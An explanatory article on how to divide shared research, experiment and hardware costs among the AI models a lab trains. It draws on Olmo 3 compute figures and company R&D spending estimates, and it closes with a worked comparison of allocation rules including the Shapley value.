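# How to divide shared research and experiment costs among the AI models a lab trains

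## What a model costs to make, and which costs are shared

A developer trains a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips to set its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Press reports and company papers often give a model's cost as a single dollar figure, which usually covers only the final training run and later tuning that directly produced the released version. The lab also spends money on salaries, many small experiments, training runs it abandons partway and the search for better methods. These are shared costs because several of the lab's models may benefit from each of them. How much of a shared cost belongs to one model depends on the rule used to divide it, and the sensible rule depends on what the person asking wants to find out.

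### From method research to release

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data, code and training logs. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. At each size, the main versions are Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip time used at each stage.

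The work starts with method research, which is the search for better network designs, training algorithms and data recipes. Much of the cost is people, and the benefit often spreads beyond the lab that paid. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to training language models, recommends starting from a proven design. It points out that Kimi K2's developers began with the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, another developer's model, and so benefited from the lessons behind it.

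Staff pay is a large part of the cost of developing a model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put research staff, including equity, at 29–49% of the development cost of four older models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4, and energy at only 2–6%. More recently, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff of all kinds and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures the research group Epoch AI took from MiniMax's stock-market listing. R&D compute is the compute a company uses for research, experiments and training, as opposed to serving users.

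Researchers then test ideas at small scale. An ablation is a test run that changes or removes one ingredient to see what it contributes. The Hugging Face engineers' rule is never to change a working recipe until a test shows that the change helps. Small runs finish quickly, so a team can try many ideas before it ties up a large cluster for weeks. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion one, so the small-model experiments also served the large model. Small-scale results don't always hold up, though. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The discarded training was a failed run, but its lessons may well serve later models.

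Data preparation takes both people and chips. The Olmo team assembled about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and trained both sizes of model on a mix drawn from it. It also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on the Frontier supercomputer to make synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates. Frontier's chips differ from the Nvidia H100s that trained Olmo 3, so their GPU-hours aren't directly comparable. Later models can train on the same data.

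In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Chip time is the main cost of this stage, and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 1.05 million H100 GPU-hours. Two shorter stages, one on more carefully chosen text and one on long documents, complete the base model. Every version built from the base benefits from it. Think and Instruct share one base at each size, but the 7-billion-parameter base can't replace the 32-billion-parameter one.

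Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and earns a reward for success. Good settings are hard to predict, so the Olmo team ran the example-answer step at four learning rates side by side. Most post-training benefits a single version, and some versions need far more than others. The 32-billion Think took 96,561 GPU-hours of its own and Instruct took 7,128, largely because long reasoning is slow to generate. Some post-training is shared, however. The team found that Instruct improved at mathematics and code if it started from the model already trained on Think's example answers, so both versions now include that step.

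Labs evaluate a model throughout its development. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) examined the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Excluding the text model Moshi is built on, test-set evaluation during training used 7.2% of the compute, and about a quarter of that went to generating samples for people to judge. Each test result applies to one model, but the tests can be reused. The Olmo team, for example, built one benchmark suite for all its base models.

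Releasing a model takes a final round of work. For Moshi, the ablations and safety analyses in the published paper took 11% of the compute. The safety analyses mostly concern Moshi itself, but any developer can learn from the ablations. Serving users afterwards also uses chips and energy, but that is a cost of running the model and is counted separately here from the cost of making it.

### Counting compute and pricing it

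Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, though definitions differ in what they include. Anyone who knows the size of a model and the length of its training text can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

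The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

If a developer discloses its hardware instead, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

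Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, the method page for Epoch AI's database of models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details for both methods, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

To get from FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the FLOP by what one chip actually achieves in an hour and multiply by the hourly rent. For the pre-training of the 32-billion Olmo 3, on 5.5 trillion tokens, the sum goes like this:

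- 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At the 41% utilisation that the team reports, it achieves about 1.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives about 723,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

This estimate is too low. Morrison and colleagues report 1.05 million GPU-hours for the same pre-training, or $2.1 million at $2 an hour. Crashes, restarts and slow periods probably account for most of the gap. The 41% applies when training is going well, while the reported hours imply something closer to 28% overall. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, but their figure also includes post-training and evaluation. It covers the 56 days from the start of training to a tested 32-billion-parameter Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. All three figures are reasonable, but they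 measure slightly different things, and none includes salaries, the search for the recipe or the synthetic data.

GPU rents also change, so the dollar cost of repeating a run can double in two years even though its FLOP count stays the same. Denain and Wu assume a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026 by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that H100 rents had risen 40%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of listings changed over that time.

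### Why hardware is itself a shared cost

A lab that buys its chips pays for them once and uses them for years on many models. Calculating the dollar cost of a single run on those chips therefore requires amortising the purchase, which means spreading the expense over the years the chips are used or the models they are used for.

The usual example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, though it is now a historical one. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire. They put the amortised cost of the final training run, meaning the hardware value it used up plus electricity, at about $40 million. Both are outside estimates, uncertain by roughly a factor of two either way for the purchase and three or four for the amortised cost, but those margins are too small to explain a twentyfold gap.

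Their method attributes the loss in value to progress in chips. Newer chips do more per dollar, so an existing chip keeps only about 72% of its value after a year. They start with the hardware's value when the run began and charge the run for the value lost during it. Of the remaining $760 million, some had been lost before the run started, and the rest was still available for other work.

Chips also lose value while idle, which complicates this. Cottier and colleagues charge a run for each hour it uses at a rate that assumes the chip works around the clock, so no model is charged for the value lost during idle hours. López-Rauhut and colleagues face the same problem in dividing up the environmental footprint of manufacturing the chips. They assume a four-year life with the hardware in use 60% of the time, and they spread the whole footprint over only the working hours. Applying their method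 to money would make each working hour about two-thirds more expensive.

Companies can also share the cost of a data centre. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A tenant doesn't need to amortise the purchase, because the rent already includes a share of it plus any margin for the owner. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as their amortised estimates.

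### Allocation and attribution

The question "What did this model cost?" can be answered by allocation or by attribution. Allocation divides a shared cost among models so that the parts add up to the total. Attribution lists what went into one model, and the same input may count in full for several models.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models show the difference. Think and Instruct share a base that took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, and each added its own post-training. The table treats the base both ways, using an even split as a placeholder for whatever allocation rule a lab might choose.

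| GPU-hours in final runs | Think 32B | Instruct 32B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: base in full for each | 1,217,473 | 1,128,040 | 2,345,513 |
| Allocation: half the base for each | 657,017 | 567,584 | 1,224,601 |

The institute used 1,224,601 GPU-hours on these runs. The attributed figures add up to nearly double that, which is a problem only if someone sums them. The allocated figures add up to the actual total, but the 657,017 GPU-hours allocated to Think would not be enough to make it, because they cover only half of the base model and Think needs all of it.

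Epoch AI has good reason to count shared base models in two ways. Its database describes individual models, so it records the full compute of a pre-trained base model for each model built on it. Denain and Wu wanted to compare all of a company's final runs with its total R&D compute spending, so they counted each base model once.

### Four questions that need different answers

An estimate of what a rival must spend to copy the model includes the full cost of the base but leaves out experiments the rival can skip. Denain and Wu observe that if most spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. It is hard to say how small that fraction is. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two companies behind the frontier, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If the rival had to buy its own cluster,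 the relevant GPT-4 figure would be the $800 million acquisition cost, which Cottier and colleagues regard as the better guide to barriers to entry.

To judge whether a model earned back its cost, a lab has to decide how much of its shared spending to charge to that model. If it charges that spending to no model, every model can look profitable while the company loses money. If it charges the full amount to each, profitable models can look unprofitable. This calculation uses the amortised cost of hardware, because the cluster goes on to earn money from other work.

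Past spending affects the cost of the next model only through what the lab can reuse. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour, compared with $2.75 million for the previous version. A successor with a new base model would cost far more. López-Rauhut and colleagues describe a similar distinction in environmental assessment, between studies that assign existing impacts to a product and studies that predict the effects of introducing it.

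Whether a law applies can depend on FLOP rather than dollars. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold in cumulative compute, and what that term includes is a separate legal question. Attribution suits a threshold on individual models better than allocation does, because if regulators divided the base model's compute among the versions built on it, a developer could lower each model's count by releasing another version. An even split would credit the 32-billion-parameter Think with 1.22 million GPU-hours if the institute had released it alone and 0.66 million once Instruct came out, although the model would be the same.

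## How much is spent outside the final training run

AI companies spend most of their R&D compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu put the share at 23% and 12% for two smaller Chinese companies. Records from individual model projects suggest that final runs take a share closer to half.

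The final run's share of development compute can also be expressed as a multiplier, which is total development compute divided by the compute of the final run. The share of about 50% from project records is a multiplier of about 2, and the share of about 10% from OpenAI's finances is a multiplier of about 10. A lab whose final run cost $100 million would have another $100 million of compute to divide among its models if the multiplier were 2, and $900 million if it were 10.

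### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI owned very few chips in 2024 and rented its compute from cloud companies, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it used. Epoch AI took the bill from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running the models for users), and $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines the two figures.

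The $1 billion research figure is an amortised charge that covers only one year's share of the money spent, so it has to be scaled up to estimate the full outlay. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which implies an outlay of $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute. The two-year schedule is a guess, and a four-year schedule would give $7 billion, while leaving the charge unadjusted would give $4 billion. Epoch AI also assumes that the whole charge comes from 2024 spending. If some of it came from 2023 research, the 2024 outlay was less than $2 billion.

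For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025. The window runs later than the spending because labs train models some time before they release them. GPT-4.5 dominates the total. Epoch AI had better evidence about its training cluster than about its FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, so it estimated the cost from chips and time:

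| GPT-4.5 final run | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product), which suits quantities that could be off by a factor in either direction. Running 63,000 chips for 122 days at 24 hours a day takes about 184 million GPU-hours, which costs roughly $390 million at $2.12 per GPU-hour.

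The lows and highs are 10th and 90th percentiles. If the three errors are independent, the same percentiles for the cost are about $205 million and $750 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but a note puts the model only slightly below the roughly $500 million cost of xAI's Grok 4. The estimate from the cluster is wide enough to be compatible with both numbers.

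Epoch AI estimated the cost of the other models from their FLOP. It put GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a midpoint of about 2.2 × 10²⁵. That midpoint implies a cost of about $33 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour. The same calculation gives about $15 million for the video model Sora Turbo, whose FLOP range spans a factor of a hundred, and about $5 million for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's early reasoning models and its updates to GPT-4o together add perhaps $5 million, using the midpoints of their ranges.

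These estimates add up to about $450 million, while the published share of 9.6% implies $480 million. A small gap is expected because the midpoint of a total is higher than the sum of the midpoints when estimates have long upper tails.

GPT-4.5 makes up more than 80% of the total, so the OpenAI figure depends heavily on outsiders' imperfect measurements of one cluster. Even with large errors, though, final runs would still be a small share of R&D compute spending. If GPT-4.5 cost $750 million, final runs would take about 16% of the $5 billion. If R&D compute instead cost $4 billion, the $480 million for final runs would be 12% of it, and if it cost $7 billion, 7%.

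A rough check in chip time also suggests that GPT-4.5 took a small share of R&D compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If growth was steady, that capacity provided about 1.9 billion chip-hours over the year. GPT-4.5 used 184 million of those hours, or about a tenth. If chip time was split between research and serving in the same way as spending, GPT-4.5's share of the R&D part was about 13%, compared with 8% when measured in dollars.

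OpenAI's audited accounts are also consistent with the $5 billion figure for compute. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that the company recorded $7.81 billion of research and development expense in 2024, which includes staff as well as compute. If compute had cost $7 billion, less than $1 billion would have been left for staff and all other research costs. That looks too little, provided the accounts charged the compute in the year OpenAI used it.

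### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year is weak evidence, and labs seldom publish their compute spending. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had to disclose theirs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to the prospectuses, which Denain and Wu used, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each sum with the final runs of models released in a period starting and ending one quarter later, which for MiniMax was calendar year 2025.

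Neither company reported the dollar cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from FLOP, using the formula in the previous section. To account for uncertain inputs, they ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws of utilisation, GPU price and, for models with missing details, FLOP. They set pre-training utilisation at 15–35%, below the usual assumption, because they assumed the models were trained on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but move data more slowly.

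Within each draw, every model gets the same price and utilisation. Denain and Wu regard these as conditions of the market or the period, so a price that is too high for one model is too high for all of them. Drawing a separate price for each model would let the errors cancel and make the totals look more certain than they are.

| Company | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Multiplier |
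|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| MiniMax without Hailuo runs | $141 million | 12.2% | $17 million | 8.2 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

MiniMax's result depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company has not disclosed in enough detail for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They call this about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total, although it is more than half of the $32 million implied by the 22.6% figure. The shares can differ because the estimates are skewed, so dividing one median by another doesn't generally give the median share. With either share, uncertainty about this one model could change the ratio considerably. Denain and Wu argue for a large figure because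 Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is a lower bound for MiniMax's other models, because the $141 million still includes whatever the company spent on Hailuo experiments.

The article's treatment of reinforcement learning is weaker. Models generate a lot of text during this stage, which uses chips inefficiently, so the cost depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The main text gives a range of 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%, and it isn't clear which produced the published shares. If reinforcement learning makes up 10% of a model's FLOP, moving from the middle of the higher range to the middle of the lower one raises the model's total cost by about 44%. Even if that applied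 to every MiniMax model, final runs would take about a third of the company's R&D compute, so the choice of range affects the exact percentages but not the headline finding.

The totals also have problems. Epoch AI gives $142 million for MiniMax's R&D compute over nine months of 2025, but Denain and Wu give a smaller figure, $141 million, for twelve months that include those nine. Unless the two figures are based on different definitions of R&D compute, one of them must be wrong. If MiniMax also spent a meaningful amount in late 2024, its final-run share is lower than 22.6%. Z.ai's $216 million covers only computing services bought from other companies. Z.ai also owns some equipment, and including the cost of that equipment would lower its 12.3% share.

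Counting models that a company sells to customers without releasing them publicly would shift the estimate in the other direction. Denain and Wu leave these models out of the final runs, but they expect the effect to be small because such models were probably light modifications of released ones.

### Company disclosures since March 2026

More recent filings cover much larger sums. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million on free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, about five times the figure for the first half of 2025.

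These numbers include a total for R&D compute but not the amount spent on final runs, so they aren't enough to calculate a multiplier. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The $5.93 billion also covers Claude's work for Anthropic's staff, some of which may have little to do with developing models.

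Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Higher prices account for part of the increase. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than multi-year agreements. If a final run's cost is estimated at lower prices than the company actually paid, dividing it by a total like this will understate the run's share of spending.

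OpenAI's later accounts also don't show how much of its R&D compute spending went to final training runs. Zitron reported $19.18 billion in R&D expenses for 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which he takes to be mostly the cost of training models. If he is right, R&D compute spending at least doubled in a year.

### What individual projects report

Much of the evidence about single projects comes from an earlier generation of models. Cottier and colleagues combined a few cases to get a multiplier for estimating the full development cost of models such as GPT-4.

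The smaller versions of GPT-3 together used 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14% as much as the largest one. Total compute was therefore at least 1.14 times that of the largest run, and almost certainly more, because this figure leaves out failures and every other experiment. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B, their attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run. An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole found half as much experimentation as training, though "training" there includes some retraining and tuning of settings.

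BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, has the most complete record of resources used outside the final training run. The final run used 37.24% of the project's energy, so the whole project used 2.7 times as much energy as the final run. The rest went largely to smaller models and other preliminary work. Cottier and colleagues check their cost estimates by applying this share to a €3 million grant for the project. This gives about $1.2 million for the final run, which is between their amortised estimate of just under $1 million and their cloud-price estimate of $2 million.

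From these cases they settled on a range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. No project in their sample reached 4, but they judged that a lab might need several large experiments before committing to a final run. For GPT-4 they report about $90 million of amortised hardware cost over all of development, compared with $40 million, including energy, for the final run. The $90 million is not further evidence for the multiplier, because they calculated it by applying the multiplier.

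The proportion was similar for SmolLM3, a newer and much smaller model. Hugging Face's engineers recorded 276,480 GPU-hours for the main pre-training run and 161,280 for ablations, debugging and the restart, so the total was about 1.6 times the main run. They had less to explore because they began with a proven design.

For Olmo 3, the multiplier depends on what counts as development. Work on synthetic data took 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier. Even if each of those equals only a fifth of an H100-hour, the work used nearly as much compute as pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. Including it would bring the multiplier close to 2 before counting any ablations, although the 7-billion-parameter model and later models also benefit from the data.

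The best-known cost figure of recent years is DeepSeek's estimate of about $5.6 million for training its V3 model, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. According to the model's technical report, this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure therefore covers only the final run and is comparable with the $390 million for GPT-4.5, not with any company's R&D budget. Multiplying it by the project median of 2.2 gives about $12 million, and multiplying it by OpenAI's 10.4 gives $58 million. Neither result is an estimate of what DeepSeek spent, but the gap between them shows how much the total depends on the multiplier.

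### Why company figures are so much higher

The two sets of numbers cover different things. A project record starts when a team begins work on a particular model and includes the tests the team ran for it. A company's R&D compute also goes to basic research, ideas that never reach any model, and teams on other projects. OpenAI's $5 billion covered all its research, from language to video, while BLOOM's developers were building one family of models.

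The studies also differ in what they count as final runs. Denain and Wu count the final run of every released model, including small ones. Cottier and colleagues compare a whole project with its largest run and treat the smaller versions as development. If they had followed Denain and Wu's rule, their multipliers would have been even lower, and the gap with the company figures wider.

Unreleased models raise the company figures. If a lab trains a large model and decides not to release it, the whole run counts as R&D compute rather than as a final run. Such a run can be missing from a project record, because people write up the models that worked.

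Growth also raises the multiplier calculated from a lab's annual spending, because a lab pays for many experiments well before it trains the model that uses them. For example, a lab might spend $1.20 on experiments for every $1 of final training, in line with the median multiplier of 2.2, and run those experiments a year ahead. If its spending is flat, its annual accounts also give a multiplier of 2.2. If its spending triples each year, then in a year with $100 million of final runs, it also spends $360 million on experiments for the next year's $300 million of final runs. Its total spending is $460 million and the multiplier is 4.6, although no model has become more expensive to develop relative to its final run.

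Real budgets have grown about this fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute fleet, measured by electrical power, tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. If Denain and Wu's $216 million uses the same definition, Z.ai spent only $33 million of it in the second half of 2024. In that case, most of the spending came near the end of the period, and some of it probably went to models released too late for the study to count. The one-quarter lag corrects for part of this, but not for research that takes a year or more to reach a product.

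Growth on this scale alone could explain MiniMax's 4.4, but not OpenAI's 10.4. In the example, a lab whose budget doubled each year, roughly as OpenAI's R&D compute did in dollars from 2024 to 2025, would have a multiplier of 3.4. The rest of the gap has to come from the wider boundary, unreleased models, or a real rise in experimentation per model.

There is some evidence of a real rise in development spending relative to the final training run. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns. By its rough estimate, the new methods let a lab cut pre-training tenfold for the same performance. They also required extensive testing, and OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5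 probably cost more to develop than its predecessor even though its final run was smaller. GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM predate this shift, so their multipliers may be too low for current models.

Finally, the company figures measure dollars, while most of the project figures measure compute or energy. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs or while someone looks for a bug. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% share in dollars would be about 17.5% in FLOP, and the multiplier would fall from 10.4 to 5.7. Half is only an assumption, but the example shows why a multiplier calculated from spending shouldn't be applied to a FLOP count.

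For a single distinct project that follows a known recipe, a multiplier of about 2 is a reasonable starting point. Applying OpenAI's multiplier of 10 to a single model charges it with a share of the whole company's research, including work for models that don't exist yet. A finance department may want that, but the result depends on how the company chooses to divide shared costs and doesn't measure what the model needed.

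### What the ratios say about catching up

A company behind the frontier should, in principle, need fewer experiments. It can read what the leaders publish, pick up rumours, or study how their models behave. It can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Sometimes it only needs to know that something can be done. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI does.

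MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, as does Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a large distillation campaign. But most of MiniMax's apparent advantage over OpenAI disappears when the Hailuo video runs are excluded, and copying a language model would not obviously save money on video research. Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share and would be lower if its own hardware were included. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and has such wide margins of error.

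The final-run share may also be the wrong measure of what the leaders' research is worth to a follower. Measuring that would require comparing the cost of reaching the same capability with and without the research. A follower that learned everything from the leaders could still spend most of its budget on experiments, if it used the savings to try its own ideas or had less money to begin with. MiniMax spent about $109 million on R&D compute outside its final runs and Z.ai about $189 million, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

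## Rules for dividing a shared cost among models

Once a lab knows how much it spent outside its final runs, it still has to decide how much of that money to charge to each model. An invented lab makes the possible rules easier to compare. It trains three models, A, B and C, in that order, and their final runs cost $10 million, $30 million and $60 million. It also spends $270 million on research:

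- $90 million on work that all three models use, such as a cleaned collection of text
- $120 million on work that only B and C use, such as a new network design
- $60 million on work that only C uses, such as a reinforcement-learning method

The lab spends $370 million in all, so its multiplier is 3.7, which falls between the multipliers from project records and those from company figures. The last $60 million isn't strictly a shared cost, and a lab with good records would charge it to C. A lab without such records has to divide the whole $270 million.

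### Four rules on the same numbers

The simplest rule is an equal split:

charge = total research ÷ number of models = $270 million ÷ 3 = $90 million

The lab needs to know only its total spending, but A's research charge comes to nine times the cost of its final run.

A proportional rule puts more of the cost on models with larger final runs:

charge = total research × the model's final run ÷ all final runs

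A accounts for 10% of the spending on final runs, so its charge is $27 million. B's is $81 million and C's is $162 million. *Allocation of indirect costs*, an article from the economics consultancy Oxera, calls this kind of rule an equi-proportional mark-up and treats it as the simplest option for costs that accountants can't trace to an activity. Each model's full cost is 3.7 times the cost of its final run, so anyone who multiplies a model's final-run cost by a company-wide multiplier is using the proportional rule.

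Under a first-user rule, the lab charges each piece of research in full to the first model that uses it. A is charged $90 million, B $120 million and C $60 million. C depends on all of the research but has the smallest charge because it came last. If the lab had trained C first, C's charge would have been the full $270 million. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, shows the same dependence on order with two investment projects that affect each other's returns. One project's depreciation (the loss of value that accountants charge against income) is $178 in the first year if it counts as the original project, and $173 if it counts as an addition to the other.

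The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by charging each model its average added cost across all possible orders of adding the models. The result is $30 million for A, $90 million for B and $150 million for C.

| $ million | Research: A | B | C | Research plus final run: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
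| Proportional | 27 | 81 | 162 | 37 | 111 | 222 |
| First user | 90 | 120 | 60 | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 90 | 150 | 40 | 120 | 210 |

Every row adds up to the $370 million that the lab spent, yet A costs anywhere from $37 million to $100 million.

### Working out the Shapley value

Suppose the models join the programme one at a time, and each model's charge is whatever research it needs that no earlier model has already covered. Three models can join in six orders:

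| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 210 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 210 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| Average | 30 | 90 | 150 |

The top row is the first-user rule. The Shapley value weights all six orders equally, since there is no reason to favor one over another.

Callen writes the three-member case as a formula. Let c(B) stand for the research cost if the lab made only B, c(A,B) for the cost if it made only A and B, and so on. Then:

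charge to B = ⅓ c(B) + ⅙ [c(A,B) − c(A)] + ⅙ [c(B,C) − c(C)] + ⅓ [c(A,B,C) − c(A,C)]

= ⅓ × 210 + ⅙ × (210 − 90) + ⅙ × (270 − 270) + ⅓ × (270 − 270) = 70 + 20 = 90

The fractions are shares of the six orders. B comes first in two of them, second after A in one, second after C in one, and last in two. For any number of models n, the general formula is:

charge to model i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

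The sum runs over every group S that contains model i, and s is the number of models in the group.

The lab can calculate research charges much more quickly by splitting the cost of each piece of research equally among the models that use it. If three models use a piece, whichever joins first adds the whole cost and the other two add nothing. Each is first in a third of the orders, so its average charge is a third of the cost. A's charge is 90 ÷ 3 = 30, B's is 30 + 120 ÷ 2 = 90, and C's is 30 + 60 + 60 = 150.

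Economists call this pattern of costs the airport game. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves all the smaller ones, just as the research for C includes everything that A and B need. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) shows that when a group costs as much as its largest member, an existing proposal for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. Under this proposal, the airport divides the cost of the shortest runway among all landings, then the cost of the next extension among all landings except those of the smallest type of aircraft, and so on up to the largest type.

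Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985) gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69. A runway for the smallest aircraft, the Fokker Friendship, had an annual capital cost of £65,899, and that cost was split equally among all 13,572 landings, at £4.86 each. Only the Boeing 707, which landed 22 times, needed the last £2,236 of runway, and its total charge was £162.24 per landing.

The airport divided its costs among landings, not airlines or types of aircraft. A lab also has to choose the unit among which it divides costs. If it counts two versions of C as separate models, four models share the first $90 million and three share the $120 million. Although the research is the same, A's Shapley charge falls from $30 million to $22.5 million and B's from $90 million to $62.5 million, while the combined charge for the two versions of C rises from $150 million to $185 million. Under the proportional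 rule, the split doesn't change A's or B's charge or C's total, as long as the two versions' final runs still cost $60 million combined.

### Why game theorists favour the Shapley value

Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Young sets them out in terms of cost:

- The charges add up to the total.
- Two models that would add the same cost to any group have the same charge (symmetry).
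- A model that adds no cost to any group has no charge.
- Dividing two pools of cost separately and adding the results gives the same answer as dividing them together (additivity).

The other rules each break at least one of these. An equal split would charge a fourth model $67.5 million even if it used none of the research. Two models that need exactly the same research can have very different charges under the first-user rule because one came earlier, and different charges under the proportional rule because one had a longer final run.

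If a rule is additive, an accounts department can divide staff costs in one month and compute costs in another, and each model's total share will be the same as if the costs had been divided together.

Young also derives the Shapley value from a condition about incentives, which is that a model's charge shouldn't rise if the cost it adds to each group of models falls or stays the same. The proportional rule violates this condition. Suppose C's team cuts the cost of its final run from $60 million to $30 million. A's share of the spending on final runs rises from a tenth to a seventh, and its research charge rises from $27 million to about $39 million, although nothing about A has changed. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric rule that always meets the condition.

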